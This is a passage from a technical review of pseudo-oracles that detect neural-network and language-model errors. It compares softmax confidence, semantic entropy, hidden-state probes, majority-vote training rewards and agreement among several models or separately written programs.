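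### Comparison with a simple confidence score

Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Pinconschi and colleagues compared their tools with a threshold on the highest softmax score. Pinconschi and colleagues excluded confidence scores because earlier work had found them unreliable, but a comparison published in October 2026 suggests that excluding them was a mistake.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared maximum softmax probability with 18 other existing checks. They used five main networks trained on ImageNet and 77 sets of difficult test images for each. Seventy-five sets contained artificially damaged photographs, and the other two contained naturally difficult photographs and artistic renditions.

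Shin and Kim report AUROC, among other measures. AUROC is the probability that a check gives a randomly chosen correct output a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect check has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results for three of the networks. It includes CANARY, a check that Shin and Kim designed.

| Check | Basis | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
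|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | the highest score | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| TrustScore | whether similar training images belong to the output class | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| Mahalanobis distance | distance from the typical activity of a class | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Deep kNN | distance from the nearest training images | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| CANARY | the highest score and part of the inner activity | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

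On these three networks, no check that used inner activity alone did better on average than the highest score. Some did worse than guessing. Shin and Kim point out that researchers designed many of these checks to detect unfamiliar inputs, which is a different task.

They also explain that inner activity adds so little because training shapes it to help the last layer separate the classes, and the softmax scores already reflect this. In one of their experiments, measuring how typical an image was of its output class, rather than of the whole training set, raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. The advantage shrank to about 0.2 points when they combined the measure with the highest softmax score.

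CANARY is designed to keep only the information that the scores leave out. It takes the activity of the last inner layer and removes its main directions of variation. It then measures how far the remainder lies from the remainders for correctly classified training images in the output class, and combines this distance with the highest score. The weights were set using labelled validation images, with the highest score getting between 70% and 95% of the weight.

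The gains in the table range from 0.0008 to 0.0088, so CANARY improves only slightly on the highest score, a check that takes almost no computation. It did at least as well as the highest score in 379 of the 385 tests and was worse by at most 0.0002 in the other six. It helped most where the highest score was less reliable.

Other checks sometimes outperform the highest score. For one network on CIFAR-100, fDBD, which measures how close the network's inner activity is to the boundary between classes, had an AUROC of 0.8007, compared with 0.7915 for the highest score and 0.7959 for CANARY. But fDBD did much worse than the highest score on some of the ImageNet networks.

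This comparison didn't include SelfChecker or Prophecy. Both can use several layers, and disagreement between layers may contain information that the last inner layer has lost. But without a test against the highest score, it's unclear how much of SelfChecker's 60.56% a developer could get from that score alone. Some newer work includes that test. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) trains a monitor on activity from five points in a network and compares it with seven other methods, including maximum softmax probability.

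### Confident errors with normal activity

SelfChecker could catch the 6 that the network read as a 1 because two layers still implied a 6. Other errors leave no such disagreement. Suppose a user writes a 4 with a closed top that looks just like many of the 9s in the training set. Every layer implies a 9, the neurons follow the usual pattern for 9s, and the score for the 9 is 0.99. The random forest, SelfChecker and Prophecy would probably all pass the output.

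Shin and Kim acknowledge this limit for CANARY, which can't detect an image that produces activity inside the classifier typical of the wrong class. They add that many of the difficult natural photographs still produce some unusual activity, which is why CANARY helped on them.

A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the closed 4 and a real 9 produce the same activity, any check that uses only this activity must pass both or fail both. The label swap between 2s and 7s produces many errors of this kind.

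Catching the closed 4 takes information from outside the network, such as which input form the user chose.

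## Signals from inside language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a softmax score for every token in its vocabulary and usually picks the next one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. Unlike the digit reader, which gives each of its ten classes one score, a language model has no list of classes and no single score for "the answer is Paris". It may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris", and the probability of that answer is spread over all these wordings.

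The probability of one exact wording is the product of its token scores. Three tokens with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.36. Long answers get low products whether or not they are right, so researchers often use the geometric mean, which here is 0.71. The mean can still be low either because the answer is uncertain or because the same answer could be phrased in many ways.

The random draw also lets a user check a language model by asking it the same question ten times and seeing whether the answers agree. This check doesn't help with a classifier that computes the same scores each time it gets the same image, as classifiers normally do.

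### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure this agreement in three steps. They sample several answers to a question, group the answers that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which a second language model (GPT-3.5 in their main experiments) decides. The formula is:

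semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

The sum runs over the groups C. In the standard version, p(C) is the total probability of the sampled answers in group C, rescaled so that the values of p(C) add up to 1. In the simpler "discrete" version, p(C) is the share of samples in the group, so this version works even when the model's probabilities are hidden.

One of their questions is "What is the target of Sotorasib?", a cancer drug. The correct answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answers G12D. With invented counts for ten samples:

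| Meaning of the answer | Samples | p(C) | −p(C) ln p(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C (correct) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| KRAS G12V | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. The highest value for ten samples is ln 10, or 2.30, which occurs when every answer means something different. Entropy computed over wordings would also be 2.30 if all ten answers were phrased differently, even if they all meant G12C.

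A pseudo-oracle also needs a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this output fails, which is a false alarm if the model's main answer is G12C. The entropy would be the same if six samples had given G12D and three had given G12C, so it can show that the model is uncertain but not which answer is right.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on six models, including LLaMA 2 Chat with 70 billion parameters, and five sets of questions. Its average AUROC was 0.790; random guessing would score 0.5. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.691, and P(True), which shows the model its own answers and reads off the probability it gives to "True", scored 0.698.

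Some false alarms come from how the answers are grouped. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when BSkyB's digital service was launched, and some samples gave "1998" while others gave "1 October 1998". The year doesn't entail the day, so the answers were put in different groups and the entropy was high, even though they didn't contradict each other. Each verdict also requires generating ten extra answers and comparing them.

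### Errors that repeat in every sample

Suppose all ten samples give the same wrong answer, G12D. They form one group with p(C) = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is 0, the lowest possible value. The wrong answer therefore passes at any threshold. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only "confabulations", errors that change with the random draw, and not mistakes that a model has learned from bad data.

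Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all mean the same wrong thing. On science questions, larger Qwen2.5 and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If that trend continues, self-consistent errors will make up a growing share of the models' mistakes.

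The table shows AUROC ranges for four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of questions:

| Check | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |

Semantic entropy was almost certain to do poorly under this definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agree. The other rows are more informative. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that token confidence could, in principle, catch consistent errors when the model gives its own words a low probability, though it hardly did so in these tests.

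Repeated errors may be a side effect of how developers make assistants. A base model has only learned to continue text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and the assistants made from them, including Qwen3-14B. They counted near-certain errors, which are wrong answers with a mean token probability of at least 0.95. The base models made 38 to 104 of these errors and the assistants made 560 to 2,061. When Huang and colleagues drew ten new samples for each of the assistants' near-certain errors, 68.4% of the errors came back identical.

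These counts make the base models' scores look more useful than they are. Few of a base model's answers reach 0.95 at all, right or wrong. For Qwen3-8B, the published counts imply these rates for a check that fails every answer below 0.95:

| Version | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 99.6% | 82% |
| Assistant | 87% | 39% |

The assistant's check misses far more errors, but the base model's check rejects four out of five correct answers.

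Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on assistants. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.790 reported by Farquhar and colleagues, whose models had also been trained to follow instructions. Because the repeated sampling covered near-certain errors, the 0.51 may apply only to near-certain answers.

### Probes that read hidden states

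A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer of the model produces at one token. A probe is a small classifier that uses this list to predict whether the answer is correct. Like the random forest in ICOS, it needs labelled examples for training.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on reasoning models, which often reach several provisional answers in one long train of thought. They split each text where words such as "wait" and "alternatively" marked a change of course. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the provisional answer from each piece and labelled it by comparing it with the true answer. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each piece.

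Many of their probes turned out to need only a weighted sum:

p = σ(w · e + b)

Here e is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in e, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty, which is −ln p for a correct answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. If the probe outputs p = 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 when the answer is right and 2.30 when it is wrong. Because strong models get most provisional answers right, Zhang and colleagues weighted correct and wrong answers differently. No training set had more than 1,000 examples.

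They tested six open models, including QwQ-32B and versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The best probes had an AUROC above 0.9. The next table shows how probes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama version did on tasks they weren't trained on. GSM8K has school mathematics, MATH and AIME have competition problems, and KnowLogic has logic puzzles.

| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
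|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the probes don't transfer reliably between mathematics and logic. The results in their table are slightly better than that suggests. The probe trained on GSM8K is close to guessing on logic, but even the logic probe scores only 0.67 there, and on AIME the logic probe beats both of the mathematics probes shown.

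Transfer harmed the probe's probabilities more than its ranking of answers. The logic probe's predictions differed from the actual share of correct answers by an average of 0.07 on its own task and 0.31 on AIME. A threshold that suits one task can therefore be badly wrong for another, even when the probe still ranks the answers well. Choosing a new threshold requires labels from the new task.

Other work has found the same limit. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes an earlier finding that probes transfer between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but fail across dissimilar ones. This suggests that models have several separate signals of truth rather than one. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of eleven models, reports that probes must be trained jointly on several datasets before they transfer.

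It also isn't clear whether a successful probe has picked up more than simple clues such as solution length and question difficulty, since long solutions and solutions to hard questions go wrong more often. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of models that pass their activity through the same layers repeatedly, controlled for such clues. When the test mixed answers to different questions, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to what question difficulty already predicted. They could still help separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which is closer to what a pseudo-oracle has to do.

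In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) probed Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 444 programming tasks at the last token of the task description, before the model had written any code. The probe predicted whether the code would be correct with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. It still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from the hidden states. The probe can therefore predict that this model will probably fail a given task, but it would give the same score to a good program and a bad one written in reply to the same prompt.

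Probes catch some of the self-consistent errors that repeated sampling misses. When Tan and colleagues tested probes on the dataset used to train them, AUROCs were 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors. When they trained probes on trivia questions and tested them on science questions, or the reverse, the range for self-consistent errors fell to 0.69 to 0.79. They improved these results by adding a probe on a second model that read the same answer.

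Farquhar and colleagues had found that a probe performed worse than semantic entropy, with the probe averaging an AUROC of 0.687. They trained it on 400 examples and used only the final hidden state, whereas Tan and colleagues picked the best layer for each probe. These choices may explain part of the difference between their results. Probes require access to a model's internal activations, so most published results are for open models and may not apply to much larger commercial models.

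### Probes trained without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) proposed a probe that needs no labelled answers. Its method, contrast-consistent search, uses the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and applies it to the model's hidden states rather than its answers.

The method starts from yes-or-no questions. For "Are cats mammals?", it runs the model on the question followed by "Yes" and again on the question followed by "No", and records a hidden state each time. These two states differ most obviously in the last word. To remove that difference, the method subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, and rescales both groups. A probe then turns the two states into p⁺, the probability that "Yes" is right, and p⁻, the probability that "No" is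 right. Training minimises:

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes inconsistency. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains that without the second term, the probe could minimize the first by outputting 0.5 for every input. With both terms, a pair of 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01.

A pair of 0.1 and 0.9 also has a loss of 0.01. A probe that gets every answer backwards therefore has the same loss as one that gets everything right, so somebody still has to check whether the answers are reversed. The obvious way is to use a few labelled questions.

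A more serious objection is that popular belief, like truth, flips between a statement and its negation. A probe that had learned to detect popular opinion would be just as consistent and confident, but it would accept every common misconception as true. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the general point that once the method has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", it finds the next most prominent feature, which may not be knowledge.

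*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) questions whether the consistency rule contributes much. Its results suggest that the paired questions and ordinary unsupervised learning account for much of the method's performance. The method also handles only questions with two possible answers, so to check "408" as the answer to a sum, a developer would first have to turn it into "Is the answer 408?".

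*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) also avoids labels by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden states. The probe could replace the ten samples with a single reading of those states. But it learns from the entropy, so an error the model repeats across samples counts as a good example, and the probe will probably pass such errors too.

### Majority answers as a training reward

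Agreement can also serve to train a model. In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, a program compares each sampled answer with the known solution and rewards the matches. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, dropped the known solution and rewarded agreement with the majority:

reward = 1 if the answer matches the most common answer among the samples, and 0 otherwise

The researchers trained on the questions of each benchmark, without the solutions, and then measured accuracy on the same questions. For each question, they sampled 64 answers to find the majority answer and trained on 32 of them. The figures are percentages of sampled answers that were correct. Qwen3-8B ran with its long reasoning mode switched off.

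| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | After | Qwen3-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9 | 40.2 | 26.9 | 46.7 |
| AMC (easier competition mathematics) | 35.6 | 68.1 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 | 82.3 | 89.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1 | 27.7 | 48.1 | 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics are large, and training on one benchmark also helped on the others. The trained models even did better than the original models' majority votes. This shouldn't happen on a single question, because if seven of ten sampled answers are 12 and three are 15, the 12s get the reward even when 15 is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the leading answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct.

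Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain the gain by the fact that each training step combines small weight changes from a whole batch of questions. At the batch sizes they studied, a question's own contribution made up less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. On 76 questions where Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong, the combined step still pushed the model towards the correct answer 82% of the time.

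This works because the errors cancel. If 100 wrong labels push the weights in unrelated directions, their sum is only about 10 times as long as one push, but if they all push the same way, it is 100 times as long. For large batches, Wilson and colleagues derive the size of the remaining sideways error, relative to the step that correct labels would give:

misdirection = ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g)

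Here ε is the share of questions whose majority answer is wrong, s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct contributions, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how strongly each kind points in a common direction. If ρ_e is 0, the misdirection is also 0, however many labels are wrong. In Qwen3-4B-Base, ρ_e was no higher than for a random reward. In all five models examined, the majority step pointed in the same direction as the correct one, within measurement error.

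Wilson and colleagues also flipped correct labels on purpose. Flipping up to 30% at random left the direction intact, but the same number of flips ruined it when they followed a common rule, always changing the labels of the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses. They therefore expect majority rewards to fail on widely held misconceptions, where many questions share an error. Even in their own runs, training on correct labels gave better results than training on majority rewards.

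Training a language model for longer on its own majority answers can make it much less accurate. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on 17,398 competition problems. Its accuracy on separate test problems at first rose about as fast as with correct labels, then peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps at 75% of the final performance that correct labels gave. After that, agreement among the model's samples jumped and accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

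*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B's training on science questions. For a problem about a sugar solution, the model worked out the correct 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. For a problem about a spinning wheel, it derived the correct formula but again answered 0. All samples agreed on 0, so both answers earned the full reward, and the semantic entropy of each set of samples would be zero.

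He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found this rise and fall with every reward they tried that came from the model itself, including rewards for confidence. The timing of the fall depended mainly on whether the model was initially more confident in correct answers, and adjusting the training settings didn't prevent it. Training on small sets of questions did, even when the model's initial majority answer to every question was wrong. This result fits the gains that Zuo and colleagues reported, but is harder to reconcile with the warning from Wilson and colleagues that errors could accumulate when a model returns to the same questions many times.

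*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons for a wrong majority. A small sample may miss the answer that the model gives most often, which drawing more samples would correct. The model's most frequent answer may also be wrong, in which case more samples won't help.

Most proposed remedies add a second source of evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check answers, so a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. *Co-rewarding* (2025) trains models on both original and reworded questions. On three Qwen models, the accuracy of the majority answer stayed stable with this method but declined sharply with plain majority voting.

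Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early. They use a small validation set with correct labels to decide when to stop, because the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls.

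## Agreement among several networks

If a language model makes the same error every time, drawing more samples from it can't expose the error, but comparing its answers with a different model's might. A cross-referencing oracle is a pseudo-oracle that runs several networks on the same input and compares their answers. It is the main alternative to checks based on invariants. It closely resembles Davis and Weyuker's original pseudo-oracle, but uses trained networks in place of separately written programs.

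### How the vote works

Srisakaokul and colleagues proposed multiple-implementation testing in 2018. It uses the most common answer among several networks as a substitute for the correct one. Guerriero and colleagues built an oracle of this kind to compare with ICOS. For each set of images, they trained three networks on the same data and let all three vote, including the network under test. If a user writes a 7, the vote can go like this:

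| Network under test | Second network | Third network | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7 | fail | error caught |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | fail | false alarm |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | pass | error missed |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | none | undecided |

An output fails only if the other two networks agree on a different answer. False alarms are rare because both of those networks would have to make the same mistake on an image that the network under test gets right.

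When the three networks give three different answers, at least two of them must be wrong, and the oracle makes no decision. These are the images a person should look at, and a cautious user could treat them as failures.

The main burden is training the extra networks and retraining them whenever the training data change. Developers must also run every network on every input. Guerriero and colleagues consider this oracle more demanding to train than ICOS or SelfChecker, but nobody has to write rules for it. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, say that it suits only tasks for which several accurate networks exist.

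DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, searches for errors by altering an image step by step until several networks give different answers, which proves that at least one is wrong. It can't find an image that all the networks misread in the same way. Sekhon and Fleming saw the method pass such shared errors as correct and flag several correct inputs.

### Error rates from agreement alone

Agreement can also show how accurate each network is, without showing which answers are wrong. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derive this for yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this digit a 7?". Two answers to such a question match if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose two classifiers have error rates e₁ and e₂, and an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. Their agreement rate is then:

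a₁₂ = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

One agreement rate can't determine two error rates. An agreement of 0.74 fits error rates of 10% and 20%, but it also fits 0% and 26%. A third classifier gives three agreement rates for three unknowns. To solve for them, rewrite the formula as:

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include classifier 1, and dividing by the equation for the remaining pair, gives:

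(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose the agreement rates are a₁₂ = 0.74, a₁₃ = 0.66 and a₂₃ = 0.62. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 1 − 2e₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8, and e₁ is either 10% or 90%. Both are possible because reversing every answer from all three classifiers would leave their agreement rates unchanged. If each classifier does better than chance, e₁ is 10%, and the same calculation gives 20% for e₂ and 30% for e₃.

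### When classifiers share errors

The calculation fails if the classifiers tend to be wrong on the same inputs. Suppose 5% of the images are so misleading that all three classifiers get them wrong, and on the rest they err independently at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The agreement rates rise to 0.753, 0.677 and 0.639, and the formula gives:

| Classifier | True error rate | Estimated error rate |
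|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 33.5% | 27.9% |

The estimates overstate every classifier's accuracy by about five points, because agreement on a wrong answer counts the same as agreement on a correct one. In the extreme case, three copies of one network always agree, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 100%.

If only classifiers 1 and 2 share the misleading 5%, while the third errs independently 30% of the time, the formula overestimates the third's error rate, at about 33%, and still underestimates the other two.

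Platanios and colleagues tested the calculation on NELL, a system that sorts noun phrases into categories such as "river" and "beverage". They used classifiers that relied on different clues, including the adjectives and verbs that appear near a phrase. The estimated error rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points, which is a lot given that many of the true error rates were below 10%. Some estimates even fell outside the range of 0% to 50%.

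The classifiers used different clues, but their errors were still not independent. For each pair of classifiers, Platanios and colleagues divided the rate of joint errors by the rate that independence predicts, and measured how far the ratio was from 1. The average distance was 8.2, so joint errors were typically up to about nine times as common as predicted.

They therefore dropped the strict assumption. With N classifiers, there are 2ᴺ − 1 unknown error rates, because every group of classifiers has its own rate of being wrong together. There are only 2ᴺ − N − 1 agreement rates, which many different sets of error rates can fit. Their method picks the set in which the errors are as close to independent as the agreement rates allow.

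With four classifiers, this reduced the average error on NELL to 0.5 points. The average error was higher on a task that matched brain scans to passages of a story, at 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11.0 with four. The method still assumes independence wherever possible, so it would also estimate the accuracy of three identical networks as 100%.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data: A Probabilistic Logic Approach* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combines agreement with logical constraints between classes, which can reveal some errors that agreement alone misses. If two categories exclude each other and the classifiers put a phrase in both, at least one classifier must be wrong, even if all the classifiers for each category agree.

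### Programs written separately

Systems can make the same errors without sharing training data. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students at two universities each wrote a version of a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested version.

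Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

The shared faults occurred in programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but rounding can make the results differ. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of all faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions.

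The 1,255 joint failures are an upper limit on the number that a pseudo-oracle would miss by comparing the programs. Each test produced 241 results, and a program failed the test if any of its results was wrong. Two programs could therefore fail the same test with different results, and comparing those results would expose the problem.

Supporters of multi-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of them of describing it inaccurately.

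The result also holds for programs written by AI. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 coding agents, which are language models equipped with programming tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Forty-eight of their programs passed the acceptance tests. A blog post, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), compares the number of tests, out of a million, on which two or more programs failed:

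| Programs | Expected if independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 27 by students, in Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| 13 by agents, in Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| 18 by agents, in Python | 57 | 424 |
| 17 by agents, in Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but in Pascal and Rust their joint failures were about 70 times as common as expected. The nearly equal totals suggest that many of the same inputs caused failures in all three languages, although totals alone can't prove it. A shared specification may also contribute to shared mistakes, but according to Shape of Code, no known published study tests this.

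### Models from different companies

Language models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
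| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Networks choose some wrong options more often than others, so their agreement on wrong answers can easily exceed the level expected from random choice. But whatever the reason for the agreement, a vote gives the wrong answer when most of the networks choose the same wrong option.

Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. After accounting for accuracy, the rate of shared wrong answers was 2 percentage points higher on Helm and 7 points higher on HuggingFace for two models from the same company than for two from different companies. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so checking a strong model against other strong models may catch fewer errors than their individual accuracy suggests.

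Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge and graded the others against its answers. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as correct if the judge had made the same mistake. It also lowered the scores of more accurate models, which lost credit whenever they were right and the judge was wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy. This matters because two accurate models will often agree simply by both being right. Their measure, CAPA, is:

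CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and each question has four options. If they err independently and choose at random among the three wrong options, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is 0.31. A value of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so it also reflects how confident the models are.

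Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Their similarity measure, CAPA, rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. Calculating CAPA requires labels, so a developer can measure shared errors on old, labeled questions but has to assume that the result applies to new ones.

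Another of their experiments shows how little a weaker model may contribute as a check. On 15 language tasks, they trained small models and larger ones on correct labels. The averages they report imply the following:

| | Small model right | Small model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Larger model right** | 76.3% | 10.0% |
| **Larger model wrong** | 2.9% | 10.8% |

The small models were right on only about 21% of the questions that the larger models got wrong. If errors had been independent, the small models would have been right on 79% of those questions, the same as their overall accuracy. When exactly one of the two was right, it was usually the larger model, so most alarms from such cases would have been false.

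Both studies appeared in the first half of 2025 and don't cover later models. The coding-agent experiment is more recent but tested only one programming problem.

### Networks trained on the same data

Guerriero and colleagues argue that training several networks on the same data is another way to extract information from the data. They suggest turning the vote into a data invariant for ICOS, so that any output that differs from the majority would fail.

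This argument works well for errors that come from the data. After the label swap between 2s and 7s, three networks trained on the old labels would all make the same mistake, so comparing their outputs would not reveal it. But networks trained on the same images can make different mistakes, for example because they have different designs or started training from different random weights.

On MNIST, each of the three networks was right about 96.5% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the other two would both have been right on about 93% of the images that one network misread, and a vote among the three would have caught at least that share of its errors. The vote caught only 36% to 50%, so the networks shared many errors, but far from all of them.

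On photographs, the networks were right only about 50% to 70% of the time. Even if their errors were independent, two of them would often fail to agree on the correct answer, so a low detection rate on photographs is weak evidence that the networks share errors.

Training on different data helps when the data caused the error. A network trained on newly labelled digits could expose the swap between 2s and 7s. But separate datasets can contain the same mistakes, and the students' programs shared faults without any training data. Using different methods helps when an error comes from how one network learned. However, the classifiers in NELL used different clues and still shared many errors.

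A network with different information about the input could do more. For example, if an input form recorded the pen's movement, a network using this record might distinguish a closed 4 from a 9 even when the finished images look identical.

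## Combining the three sources in one pseudo-oracle

Each source of invariants can catch errors that another misses. For example, an input form can reveal that a closed 4 has been misread, even if the network classifies it as a 9 at every layer. If the network misreads an 8 as a 3 and the form accepts the 3, a close pair of scores can still reveal the error. Guerriero and colleagues built ICOS (Image Classification Oracle Surrogate) to use domain, data and model invariants together.

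### One violation is enough

ICOS checks the domain rules first, then the pixel rules from the decision tree, and finally the random forest that examines the network's scores. It fails the output at the first violation and skips the remaining checks.

In one set of examples from MNIST, a domain rule flagged a 9 that the network had misclassified as a 0, a pixel rule flagged an 8 misclassified as a 7, and the forest flagged a 6 misclassified as an 8. The pixel rules also flagged a 4 and the forest flagged another 6, though the network had classified both correctly.

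ICOS fails an output if at least one check fails it, so the order of the checks does not change the verdict. The order affects only how much work ICOS does and which source is credited with detecting a failure.

Under this rule, adding a check can't lower either the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. Every earlier fail verdict stays in place, so ICOS catches at least as many errors as before and raises at least as many false alarms. If f_D, f_T and f_M are the false-alarm rates of the domain, data and model invariants on their own, the combined rate F has these limits:

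max(f_D, f_T, f_M) ≤ F ≤ f_D + f_T + f_M

F equals the sum if no correct output violates more than one kind of invariant, and is lower if some do. The same limits apply to detection rates.

Suppose a network reads 960 of 1,000 digits correctly. If the domain rules reject none of the 960, the pixel rules reject 6 and the forest rejects 5, then ICOS raises between 6 and 11 false alarms. If the three sources catch 26, 3 and 4 of the 40 errors, ICOS catches between 26 and 33. To get the best result, 33 errors caught with 6 false alarms, the checks would have to catch different errors but raise their false alarms on the same outputs.

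A higher detection rate therefore doesn't prove that a new source is useful. Even a check that fails 10% of outputs at random would raise a detection rate of 77% to about 79%, but it would also raise a false-alarm rate of 0.8% to nearly 11%.

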